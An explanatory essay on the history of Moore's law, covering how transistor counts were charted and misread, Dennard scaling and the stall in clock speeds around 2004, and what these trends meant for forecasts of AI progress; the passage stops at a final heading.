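# Moore's law in the late 2000s and what transistor counts implied for AI progress

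## Moore's law and why AI forecasters cared about it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965, and the industry kept close to the two-year pace for about half a century. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes it as an observed long-term trend, not a law of nature. The Soft Machines blog essay *Moore's Law, past and future* treats the doubling as a schedule that chip makers and their suppliers shared, and that came true partly because they planned around it.

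The observation concerns manufacturing, but it became important to people who forecast artificial intelligence. If a machine needs some large amount of computation to match a person, and the computation a given sum can buy grows by a steady percentage each year, then the date of human-level AI can be calculated. The best-known forecaster to use such a curve is the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year by which an AI will do everything a human can do, and 2045 as the year of the "Singularity", when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He bases both dates on an exponential trend in technology. In the mid-2000s, many people thought the hardware part of that trend was ending, which would have undermined forecasts of this kind.

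### Transistors, chips and operations

A transistor is an electrical switch that is either on or off. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon containing many transistors and the wires between them. Small groups of transistors form circuits that add, compare or store binary numbers, and a processor is a chip, or part of one, that uses these circuits to carry out a program's instructions. Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) reported that the cost per component was then lowest with about 50 components on a circuit. Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* puts a current AI accelerator from the chip designer Nvidia at more than 200 billion transistors. That figure is for a package, which can hold several pieces of silicon, so it is not strictly comparable with a count for one chip.

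Transistor count is the number of transistors on one chip, and transistor density is the number per square millimetre. A manufacturer can raise the count without raising the density by making the chip larger instead of shrinking the transistors.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing named after a length, such as 45, 7 or 3 nanometres. The length once described real features of the transistor. Each generation made those features about 30 percent smaller in both directions, so a transistor took up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its former area and twice as many fitted into the same space. The names stopped matching the features in the mid-1990s. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, Samuel K. Moore gives the example of the 130-nanometre node, whose transistors had gates (the part that turns the current on and off) only 70 nanometres long. By 2011 the mismatch had reversed, and Intel's 22-nanometre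 transistors had 26-nanometre gates. Node names still show the order of the generations, but measuring how tightly the transistors are packed requires their density, which was about 100 million per square millimetre at the 7-nanometre node.

A processor works in step with a regular electrical pulse. Its clock speed is the number of pulses, or cycles, per second, and a gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. A higher clock speed lets a processor do the same work in less time, but designers can also make it do more work in each cycle. For that reason, Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, calls clock speed an instructive but not necessarily good measure of performance.

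AI computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. FLOP/s, which many texts confusingly write as FLOPS, is the number of these operations per second. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, consist largely of such additions and multiplications. Number formats differ in precision, and *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that less precise multiplications take fewer transistors, a saving that AI chip designers exploit. Two FLOP/s figures are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same number format.

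### A claim about counts

Moore's law here refers only to the doubling of transistor counts. People often use the name for the claim that chips get faster, computing gets cheaper, or AI gets better, but each of these claims can be false even while transistor counts keep doubling.

The oldest confusion about Moore's law is between transistor counts and speed, and for a long time it did no harm. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, a Microsoft Research report, compares two Intel processors. The 8080 of 1974 had 4,500 transistors and ran at 2 million cycles per second, while the Core 2 Duo of 2006 had 291 million transistors and ran at 2.93 billion. The transistor count rose about 65,000 times and the clock speed 1,465 times. For three decades, buyers who expected the next processor to be faster were right, whatever the reason. According to *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011),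 a US National Research Council study, the public came to see Moore's law as a promise of faster computers.

The claim about price is closer to Moore's own paper, which was about the number of components that gave the lowest cost per component. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) defines Moore's law by the falling cost of making a transistor. On that definition, the law can falter even while transistor counts keep rising on schedule. Stanford University's *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2025) describes a widespread belief that computing will always get cheaper, then reports that the growing complexity of chips is raising the cost of making them. If a chip with twice the transistors costs twice as much, Moore's law has held for transistor counts, but the customer has gained little.

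Inferring AI progress from hardware progress is the largest leap in the argument. Soft Machines notes that people use Moore's law as shorthand for accelerating change in general, including the approach of superhuman AI, and objects that different technologies improve at different rates. Ordinary software also gives reason for caution. Larus found that the recommended processor and memory for successive versions of Windows rose about as fast as transistor counts. Much of the gain went into new features, richer displays and programming languages that made developers' work easier, and word processors improved much less than the processors they ran on.

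### Doubling times and yearly factors

Writers on hardware sometimes give growth as a doubling time and sometimes as a yearly factor, and it is easy to misjudge one against the other. A quantity that doubles every *m* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*m*) each year, so doubling every 24 months is growth by a factor of 1.41 a year, and doubling every 18 months is a factor of 1.59. The doubling time in years is log 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor, so a quantity that grows by a factor of 1.3 a year doubles every 2.6 years.

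Between the two Intel processors, the transistor count rose 65,000-fold in 32 years. That is a factor of 1.41 a year, or a doubling every 24 months, which matches Moore's law almost exactly. Clock speed rose by a factor of 1.25 a year and took about three years to double. Over the whole period, the transistor count grew 44 times as much as the clock speed. The gap between the two rates looks small on a logarithmic chart, where constant growth appears as a straight line and both lines look steep.

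Small differences in the yearly growth factor matter because they compound. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year in its November 2026 update, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. The table compares this growth rate with some slower ones.

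| Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor over ten years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | 5 | about 10 million | Training compute of frontier language models (Epoch AI) |
| 18 months | 1.59 | about 100 | Single-processor performance before 2004 (National Research Council) |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 | Transistors per chip under Moore's law |
| 2.6 years | 1.3 | 14 | Processor gains implied by a comparison in CSET |
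| 10 years | 1.07 | 2 | Single-processor performance after 2004 (National Research Council) |

The rows for single processors measure performance by clock speed, and the later one is partly the council's forecast for the years to 2020. The CSET report equates a chip that is a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor with 26 years of Moore's-law improvement in such processors. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings, so the comparison assumes one doubling every 2.6 years. If efficiency doubled as often as transistor counts, the same gain would take 20 years.

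### From transistors to AI

Several quantities lie between the number of transistors on a chip and the ability of an AI system, and each has its own rate of growth. The chain runs from transistors per chip to useful operations per transistor, then to the price per operation, the money spent, algorithmic efficiency and finally AI capability. Most of it is plain multiplication and division:

price per operation = cost of buying and running a chip ÷ (transistors per chip × useful operations per transistor over the chip's life)

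training compute = money spent ÷ price per operation

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given result requires. If a better method reaches the same result with half the compute, the factor is 2, which helps the developer as much as doubling the hardware budget would.

Useful operations per transistor is the least familiar of these quantities. Some transistors on a chip do arithmetic, while others store data, control its movement or sit idle. Adding a second processor to a chip roughly doubles the transistors at work, but a program written as a single sequence of steps can use only one of the two, and Sutter warned that two 3 GHz processors do not make a 6 GHz one. Design can also raise the figure. CSET's thousandfold advantage comes largely from arranging transistors for the calculations that AI needs, with many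 of them running at once and at low precision. The advantage holds only for AI algorithms, and CSET's estimates range from tens to thousands of times, but even the low end equals many years of ordinary progress in general-purpose processors. In a much more recent example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6 times.

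Higher spending can offset a slowdown in hardware, or far outweigh it. Suppose the doubling time of transistor counts slips from 24 months to 36. After ten years, chips have 10 times as many transistors as at the start, instead of the 32 times that Moore's law predicted. All else being equal, a budget that grows 12 percent a year makes up the shortfall. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, far more than Moore's law could supply. Even if transistor counts had kept growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, and every new transistor had added a proportional amount of computation at no extra cost, other factors would have had to contribute a factor of 3.5 a year.

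Algorithmic efficiency can't be predicted from transistor counts either. Larus cites an estimate that improvements in compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, double the speed of programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4 percent a year. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to neural networks, whose methods improve at their own pace.

The last step, from effective compute to capability, requires experiments rather than multiplication. Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines many tests, and the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Researchers can only learn how many points are gained by multiplying training compute by a given factor if they train models and test them. A forecaster therefore could not work out a date for human-level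 AI from transistor counts alone, even with the count for every chip until 2040.

AI progress also drives progress in chips. According to Soft Machines, the supply of computing power grew exponentially in the 1980s and 1990s and the opportunity lay in finding uses for it, whereas AI has now made demand grow exponentially. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) also names demand from AI as a force behind new methods of chip fabrication, memory and interconnection. Better AI brings in money that pays for better chips, so the factors depend on one another, which is another reason a forecast that extrapolates each one separately can go wrong.

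### The situation from 2004 to 2010

In the mid-2000s, processor clock speeds stopped rising as they had before. Intel gave up its plans for a 4 GHz chip in the autumn of 2004, and clock speeds settled near 3 GHz. Smaller transistors no longer brought a matching fall in power (the end of Dennard scaling), so the chips ran too hot. Transistor counts kept climbing. Larus wrote in May 2008 that the industry could still double them every two years, and that chip makers were using the extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on each chip. In December 2010 Kurzweil's website carried an item from New Scientist's *Future computing boosts will need a revolution* (2010), which reported the National Research Council's warning that decades of growth in performance would halt without new kinds of software and chips. Forecasters who had tied AI to hardware wanted to know whether the trend would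 continue. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the future of AI, asked visitors to its website The Uncertain Future to estimate when Moore's law would level off, as part of a longer calculation about when human-level AI would arrive. The answer depended on whether they meant the transistor count, which was still doubling, or the speed of a single processor, which was not.

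## How transistor counts were charted and misread

The usual evidence that transistor counts kept doubling was a chart on which decades of chips lie close to a straight line. Moore changed what he was counting between 1965 and 1975, other people changed his doubling time, and the slope depends on which chips the chart's author plots, so the line isn't one measurement repeated for forty years, although it looks like one.

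### The cheapest chip of 1965

Moore wrote his 1965 article to persuade readers that putting many components on one chip would become the cheap way to build electronics. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make whether it held five components or ten, so adding components lowered the cost of each. But any component could be faulty, and a single fault could ruin the chip, so the yield, or share of chips that worked, fell as chips became more complex. Beyond a certain number of components, the waste outweighed the saving. In his *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995), Moore put the number at which each component cost least at about ten for 1962. By 1965 it had risen to 50.

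A simple model shows where such a minimum comes from. Suppose that every chip costs the same to make, that each component works with probability *p*, and that a chip with *n* components is good only if all of them work. The cost per component in a good chip is then proportional to

1 ÷ (*n* × *p*^*n*)

which is lowest when *n* = −1 ÷ ln *p*. If 98 percent of components work, the cheapest chip has about 50 of them, and 36 percent of the chips are good. For the cheapest chip to have 65,000 components, the failure rate has to fall from 2 percent to about 15 in a million. Moore's article contains no such formula, and real faults are not independent of one another. Still, the model explains why he treated the growth of chips as a problem of improving yields, for which he thought engineering effort would be enough.

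In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore recalled critics who pointed out that only 10 to 20 percent of transistors came out working. They calculated that even at 20 percent, a circuit of eight transistors would work less than three times in a million (0.2^8).

Moore had very little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the trend line in an internal version of his paper ran through five points from 1959 to 1964. The first point on the published chart was a single transistor from 1959, and the last was a device with about 60 components in the laboratory of his employer, Fairchild Semiconductor. Six yearly doublings from one component give 64, and ten more give 65,536, hence his forecast of 65,000 components by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost of a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. He later said he had never expected the extrapolation to be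 precise.

### The revision of 1975

Moore returned to the forecast ten years later, when he was at Intel. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he reported that the number of components had roughly doubled every year, and he attributed the growth to three factors, including larger chips and finer lines. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold since 1959. Line widths had shrunk from 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5, and Moore estimated that narrower lines and gaps had raised density about 32-fold.

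Together these two changes accounted for a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling required about a 65,000-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design. Engineers had reduced the space used for wiring and for the barriers that isolate components, and fit more components into the area this freed.

Of the 16 doublings since 1959, larger chips had supplied 4.3, finer lines 5 and better design 6.6, but Moore expected the gains from design to end soon. The newest chip on his chart was a memory made of charge-coupled devices, which store data as small packets of electric charge and pass them along a row. Its parts already sat so close together that he expected better design to add no more than another factor of four. Moore explained in 2006 that he had rounded design's share up to half. With half the doublings gone, the same growth would take twice as long,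 so a doubling every year became a doubling every two years. Without the rounding, the two remaining sources would have doubled the count about every 21 months.

Moore expected yearly doubling to continue until about 1980 before slowing, because Intel was developing larger charge-coupled memories. Those memories failed as products because alpha particles from the packaging material wiped out stored bits, and the slower pace began immediately. His prediction of the slower rate was about right, but the five extra years of yearly doubling made his forecast for 1980 and after too high by a factor of 5.7.

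The 1975 figures also contain a discrepancy. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi pointed out that Moore's calculation requires a chip with about 64,000 components, while his chart puts the 16,384-bit memory chip at about 32,000. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) also gives the chip 32,000 components, of which 16,000 were transistors. This is still a good result for a forecast, since it missed only one doubling out of sixteen. Moore's components included resistors, diodes and capacitors, whereas later charts count only transistors, which halves the figure for this chip again.

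Moore made a more important change to which chips he plotted, without drawing attention to it. In 1965 he had plotted the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips on the market. Tuomi doubts that the charge-coupled memory was ever the cheapest way to buy components, since Intel stopped making it after a few months. By 1979 Moore himself was describing the curve as a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted from 1977 and 1978 had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the limit allowed.

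Each point on the 1965 line marks the chip with the lowest cost per component in a given year, while the points on the 1975 line show only what some manufacturer built and sold. Many accounts still confuse the two. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, a history of the subject, states that the law concerns the chip with the lowest cost per component, not the largest possible count. That is correct for 1965, but not for what Moore charted in 1975.

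### Where 18 months came from

Moore first said that transistor counts would double every year, and later every two years. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), he said that the best-known figure, 18 months, was not his. In *Keynote Transcript* (2003), a speech to circuit engineers, he attributed it to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House started from the two-year doubling, added that transistors were also getting faster, and concluded that computer performance would double every 18 months. Moore's own chart of Intel processors from 1971 to 2003 showed performance growing by about 50 percent a year, or doubling about every 20 months.

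Tuomi doubts this explanation. He argues that people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising too slowly to make up the difference. But if performance is the transistor count multiplied by the clock speed, clock speed needs to double only every six years to shorten the doubling time from 24 months to 18. Tuomi's own figures show that the clock speed of desktop computers rose about fourfold in the first decade of his data, or doubled every five years. House's calculation therefore works, but its assumption that twice as many transistors do twice as much work is weak. Between 1971 and 1995, the number of instructions per second that Intel's processors could carry out doubled only about every three years, although Tuomi warns that this measure ignores how much each instruction does.

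People then began applying the 18-month figure to transistor counts, which it had not originally described. In April 2002 Intel stated on its website that Moore had predicted a doubling of transistors every 18 months, but it later removed the figure. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's official planning document, defined Moore's law the same way, yet its near-term forecasts for processors assumed a doubling every three years. Tuomi also cites a Physics Today article in which a caption described a fourfold increase every three years, or a doubling every 18 months, although the data showed a doubling every 26 months.

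The 18-month figure had some basis in memory chips. Semiconductor Digest calculates that larger chips and finer lines together raised the transistor count by nearly 60 percent a year after 1975, more than the 50 percent implied by Moore's original breakdown, and that memory followed the resulting 18-month trend through the 1980s and into the early 1990s. The figure was badly wrong for processors. Over 40 years, doubling every 18 months produces about 100 times as many transistors as doubling every 24 months.

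### Tuomi's test on Intel's processors

Tuomi, then a visiting scientist at a European Commission research centre in Seville, observed that hardly anyone who cited Moore's law had checked it. He began with figures from Intel's website, which ran from the first microprocessor in 1971, with 2,250 transistors, to the Pentium 4 in 2000, with 42 million. Doubling every 18 months from the 1971 chip would have given about 1.5 billion transistors by 2000, 35 times the real number. Doubling every two years would have given about 52 million, 10 million too many.

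Between the two end points, the count grew from 2,250 to 42,000,000, a factor of about 18,700. That is 14.2 doublings in 348 months, or one every 24.5 months on average, which is almost exactly the rate Moore predicted in 1975.

Tuomi plotted the transistor counts of every Intel processor up to the Celeron and the Pentium III and fitted a separate trend to each of three periods. In the first decade, the count doubled about every 22 months. After Intel introduced the 80386 family, the doubling time was closer to 33 months. Across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families, the doubling time was about 54 months, less than half the speed of Moore's law.

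Growth was slower than average in these three periods, but the overall doubling time was still 24.5 months because growth was very fast at the end. The Pentium II of 1997 had about 7.5 million transistors, whereas doubling every two years from 1971 would have given 18 million. Intel was then about two and a half years behind schedule. By 2000 the Pentium 4 was less than eight months behind, so the count had doubled every 14 or 15 months in between. This lowered the average doubling time from 27 months for 1971 to 1997 to 24.5 months for 1971 to 2000.

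Much of the final spurt came from cache, a small, fast memory that keeps data close to the circuits that use it. Memory packs transistors more densely than the rest of a processor. Intel had put some cache on the processor chip since the 80486, but for almost a decade a second, larger cache remained on separate chips. In the Pentium Pro and Pentium II, this second cache shared a package with the processor but sat on its own piece of silicon, so its transistors did not count towards the processor's total. Then Intel moved it onto the main chip. The 300 MHz Celeron of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. A second version with the same clock speed, released a couple of months later, had 19 million, and the additional transistors were memory.

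Cache keeps a processor from wasting many cycles waiting for distant memory, but it does no arithmetic. Part of the slow period in Tuomi's data, and part of the recovery after it, reflect a decision about where to put the cache. By 2001, cache made up most of the Pentium 4's transistors.

These deviations are easy to miss on a chart. An average taken between two end points leaves out everything between them, and a logarithmic scale makes the deviations look small. The range from 2,250 to 42 million transistors spans 4.3 powers of ten. In 1997 the Pentium II had well under half the predicted number of transistors, but on a chart ten centimetres tall covering that range, the shortfall is a gap of nine millimetres.

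### Choosing the chips and the dates

Anyone charting transistor counts also has to choose which chips to plot. Counts grew faster on memory chips than on processors for most of the period Tuomi studied. In the mid-1970s, Intel's largest memory chips had more than 16,000 transistors, while its 8080 processor had 4,500. A line that begins with processors and ends with memory chips will therefore be steeper than either trend alone. Even a single processor family can require a choice, since Intel sold 18 variations of the Pentium II.

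The choice of date can matter just as much. Sixteen-kilobit memory chips were available in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that 1983 is the better date if the chart is meant to show when a chip was cheapest to make, as Moore's first one did. If counts double every two years, moving a chip's date by seven years changes its position relative to the trend by a factor of 11. Manufacturers also tend to demonstrate a chip years before they sell it in quantity. They first showed a one-gigabit memory chip in 1997, shipped samples in 1999 and expected volume production in 2003.

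One of Tuomi's examples shows how much the doubling period depends on the starting date. To illustrate the 33-month period, he cites a rise from 275,000 transistors on the 80386 "in 1988" to 1.4 million on a version of the 80486 at the end of 1992. Those dates imply a doubling roughly every two years. But Intel introduced the first 80386 in 1985, and measured from then, the same rise implies a doubling every three years. Tuomi's 33-month figure comes from a trend fitted to many processors, so the example does not refute it but shows that it is approximate.

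### Which of the criticisms survive

Tuomi concluded that Moore's law had never been valid. Kurzweil replied in 2003, defending exponential growth as a property of computing in general, of which Moore's law was only one case. That defence is compatible with almost everything Tuomi found about the history. Moore did not give 18 months as the doubling time, he changed his definition, and the counts rose unevenly. Even so, Tuomi's own end points give a long-run average doubling time close to two years.

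Tuomi's verdict is fair if Moore's law means a steady doubling at fixed intervals, but too harsh if it means an average over decades. Someone using the two-year rule between 1993 and 1997 would have been badly wrong about Intel's next few processors but would have predicted the count thirty years ahead well. Tuomi also expected the industry's self-sustaining growth to end soon, because computing was becoming too large a part of the economy to grow without regard to demand, but transistor counts kept doubling for about two more decades.

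Tuomi's analysis of prices was weaker. Economists had estimated how fast computer prices fell after adjusting for improvements in quality, and around 1990 their results clustered between 20 and 30 percent a year. Tuomi converted these rates into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but the correct figures are 37 and 23 months. A price that falls by 20 percent a year is at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 of its starting level after three years. Tuomi had calculated the doubling times of a quantity that *grows* by 20 or 30 percent a year.

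After the correction, Tuomi's conclusion still holds for the earlier decades, since even 23 months is longer than 18, but not for the late 1990s. In one set of estimates, by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues, desktop computer prices fell 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi took this to mean that prices halved every 24 months, but at that rate they halve every 16, which is faster than the popular version of Moore's law he was disputing.

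In a rival estimate for 1995 to 2000, Ariel Pakes found that computer prices fell only 17 percent a year, or by half every 45 months. The two results differ so much because economists disagree about how to value a better computer. For example, being able to connect to the internet makes a computer worth more but has little to do with its processor. Tuomi's doubts about how computer prices were measured are therefore better supported than his conclusion that prices had fallen too slowly.

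### Count and density

Another popular version of Moore's law replaces the number of transistors on a chip with the number per square inch. Tuomi traces one widely quoted example to the technology writer Robert X. Cringely, who wrote that this density doubles every 18 months. Moore had included growth in chip size in his count from the start, and in 1975 he estimated that density had risen far less than the count. The count also rose much more than density between the Core 2 Duo of 2006 and Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator of 2022.

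The Core 2 Duo has 291 million transistors and a commonly quoted area of 143 square millimetres. The usual figures for the H100 are 80 billion transistors and 814 square millimetres. The transistor count therefore grew 275-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 2 years, as Moore's law predicts. Density grew 48-fold, from about 2 million transistors per square millimetre to 98 million, doubling every 2.9 years. The rest of the growth in transistor count came from making the chip 5.7 times as large.

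| Comparison | Growth in count | Growth in area | Growth in density | Count doubled every | Density doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1975, Moore's trend line | 65,000 times | 20 times | 3,200 times | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 1974–2006, Intel 8080 to Core 2 Duo | 65,000 times | 7 times | 9,000 times | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 2006–2022, Core 2 Duo to Nvidia H100 | 275 times | 5.7 times | 48 times | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |

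The middle row uses The Chip Letter's figure of 20 square millimetres for the 8080. Each of the last two rows compares only two chips, and the final row compares different kinds of chip, which Tuomi warned about. Desktop processors have to be cheap enough for ordinary buyers, while data centres will pay for much larger chips, so some of the difference in area reflects the market for AI hardware more than changes in manufacturing. Comparing successive process nodes would better measure how fast transistors were shrinking.

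Density had lagged behind transistor count before, though. Moore told the engineers in 2003 that manufacturers had for many years halved the dimensions of chip features about every six years, which doubles density every three. They had shortened the doubling time to two years only in the most recent generations.

The distinction matters because manufacturers pay for silicon by area. Moore liked to say that the industry sold real estate at a nearly constant price of about a billion dollars an acre, or roughly 25 cents per square millimetre, with processors at about twice that. If the price per area is constant, transistors get cheaper when they are packed more densely, but not when the chip is made larger. The cost per transistor would then have fallen 48-fold between the Core 2 Duo and the H100, rather than 275-fold, and by less if the price per area rose.

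For this reason, Semiconductor Digest proposed in 2003 that Moore's law be defined by density instead of transistor count. It argued that cheaper transistors benefit every product, including dishwashers, whose chips don't need a billion of them. The count is still the better guide to what a single large chip can do, and AI developers have wanted very large chips. But part of the count's growth comes from chip area, which is hard to extrapolate. Another 5.7-fold increase in area after the H100 would produce a chip nearly seven centimetres on each side, with far more room for the defects that limited yields in 1965.

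One of Moore's own extrapolations had already failed. In 1975 he said that wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, had been growing about as fast as the chips and could be expected to continue. A colleague at Intel later extended the curve and found that it predicted a 57-inch wafer by 2000, but the wafers Moore admired in 2006 were 12 inches across.

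## Why clock speeds stopped rising around 2004

According to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, a history of the period, Intel's processors reached 2 GHz in August 2001 but only about 3.4 GHz by late 2004. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2022, the Core i9-13900K, reaches 5.8 GHz only in short bursts. Heat limited clock speeds because by 2004 engineers could hardly lower chip voltages any further.

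### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues calculated what happens when a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. The transistor gets faster, while the power per unit of chip area stays the same. This rule is Dennard scaling, and it follows from the formula for the power a chip uses in switching:

P = *N* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

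*N* is the number of transistors, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock speed. *C* is the capacitance, the electric charge a transistor has to move per volt when it switches, including the charge on the wires it drives. Each switch takes energy proportional to *C* × *V*², so power is proportional to *N* × *C* × *V*² × *f*, provided that the same share of transistors switches in every cycle.

With every length at 0.7 of its old value, a new process node fits twice as many transistors into the same area. As the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value because the wires get shorter. If the voltage also falls to 0.7, its square falls to 0.49. Smaller transistors switch sooner, so the clock speed can rise by a factor of 1.4. The new power, relative to the old, is

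2 × 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 = 0.96

or about 1. The chip has twice the transistors, runs 40 percent faster and gives off no more heat. Most of the saving comes from the voltage, because the formula squares it. If the voltage stays where it was, the result is 2 × 0.7 × 1.4 = 1.96, and the chip's power doubles.

Chip makers never followed the scaling rules exactly. In the late 1980s and early 1990s they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts to suit the rest of the computer, while features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. By the formula, that fourfold shrink would have raised the power per unit of area 16-fold. Processors of that time used only a few watts, so they had room for an increase.

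Voltages did fall after that, but too slowly. According to *System Drivers* (2005), from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), voltage had fallen to 0.85 of its previous value in each generation instead of 0.7, while clock speed had doubled instead of rising by a factor of 1.4. At those rates, the formula gives a doubling of power per generation (second row of the table).

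| Change in one generation | Transistors | Capacitance | Voltage squared | Clock speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's recipe | 2 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Historical practice, from ITRS rates | 2 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Voltage fixed | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Voltage and clock speed both fixed | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Processors had therefore been getting hotter for years before 2004, even though voltage was falling. Clock speeds rose partly because power use grew from a few watts in early processors to the most that buyers would pay to cool. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) put that maximum at 167 watts for a high-performance processor in 2005 and 198 watts from 2008 to 2020. For hand-held devices it was 3 watts. These limits depend as much on cost and comfort as on physics, and the National Research Council pointed out that people don't want to hold a hot phone.

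The last row of the table shows that chip makers also have a problem at a constant clock speed. If the voltage is fixed and all the new transistors are in use, power still rises by 40 percent per generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. The supply voltage has to be well above that threshold, or the transistor switches slowly. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers therefore have to lower the threshold too, which makes the transistor leak more current.

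Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor that is supposed to be off. Electrons have to get over an energy barrier to cross the transistor, and a few always have enough heat energy to do so. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. In a conventional transistor, changing this current tenfold takes a change in gate voltage of at least

(*kT* ÷ *q*) × ln 10

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *q* the charge of an electron. At room temperature *kT* ÷ *q* is about 26 millivolts and ln 10 is 2.3, which makes 60 millivolts. Real transistors need somewhat more.

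At best, a transistor's current falls tenfold for every 60 millivolts below its threshold, so a transistor with a threshold of 300 millivolts has 100,000 times less current when off than at the threshold. One generation of Dennard scaling multiplies the threshold by 0.7, which lowers it to 210 millivolts and reduces that ratio to about 3,200. Each transistor then leaks about 32 times as much, and the chip has twice as many of them. In a poorer transistor, which needs 90 millivolts for each tenfold drop, the same step raises leakage only tenfold, but that transistor leaked 46 times as much to begin with.

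The minimum gate voltage needed to change a transistor's leakage current tenfold depends on temperature and physical constants, not on the transistor's size. Better manufacturing can bring a conventional transistor closer to the room-temperature limit of about 60 millivolts, but never below it. Engineers could accept a tenfold or greater increase in leakage when it was a negligible part of a chip's power, but by the 90-nanometre node it was a large part.

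Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate, which had to get thinner as the transistor shrank. *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), posted on Kurzweil's website, the Kurzweil Library, summarized a New York Times report. The summary described the most critical parts of transistors as five or six atomic layers thick and quoted Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, as saying that "classical scaling is dead".

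Small irregularities in manufacturing made the problem worse. Slides by the chip designer Naffziger (2006) show chips whose top speeds differ by a factor of 1.25 and whose leakage differs more than threefold. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest transistors allow, and its smallest transistors determine how much it leaks. Raising the voltage speeds up the slow transistors, but power use rises with the square of the voltage.

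The roadmap's voltage forecasts slipped accordingly. The 2001 edition projected that high-performance processors would reach 0.5 volts by 2013. The 2005 edition moved the date to after 2018, and the 2007 edition to after 2022. By 2005 the industry's planners had given up on Dennard scaling, at least for voltage. The 2005 tables show voltage falling from 1.1 to 0.7 volts by 2020, while gate length shrinks from 32 to 6 nanometres. Dennard scaling would have brought the voltage down to 0.2 volts.

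### Shorter pipeline stages

Clock speed historically doubled with each generation. Faster transistors contributed a factor of roughly 1.4, and the ITRS chapter attributes the other factor of 1.4 to shorter pipeline stages.

A pipeline divides the work on each instruction into stages, like an assembly line. Each stage must finish in one clock cycle, so dividing the work into smaller stages lets the clock run faster on the same transistors. Engineers measure the length of a cycle in delays of a standard circuit, an inverter that drives four identical inverters. A cycle lasted about 32 of these delays at the 180-nanometre node and 24 to 26 at the 130-nanometre node. Intel took this approach furthest with the Pentium 4. In the preface to its technical journal, Intel (2001) advertised a 20-stage pipeline, twice the previous depth, and clock speeds of 1.3 to 1.5 GHz.

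Dividing the work into more pipeline stages could raise clock speeds only so far. A clean clock pulse needs a cycle of at least 6 to 8 gate delays. Each stage also needs a circuit to hold its result until the next cycle, which takes 2 or 3 delays however little work the stage does. If a cycle has 12 delays and 3 of them are used to hold the result, halving the remaining work shortens the cycle to 7.5 delays. The clock then runs 60 percent faster instead of twice as fast, and the cycle is already close to its minimum. A deep pipeline also loses more unfinished work whenever the processor predicts the wrong next instruction, and the faster clock uses more power.

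The roadmap put the practical minimum at 10 to 12 gate delays per clock cycle and assumed 12 from the 90-nanometre node on. After that, clock speeds could rise only as fast as transistor speeds did. With a new generation every two years, growth would have dropped from about 41 percent a year to about 17 percent, even without heat problems. Extrapolating the clock speeds of the 1990s meant assuming that designers could keep reducing the number of delays per cycle, which they could do only a few times.

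### The Pentium 4 and Tejas

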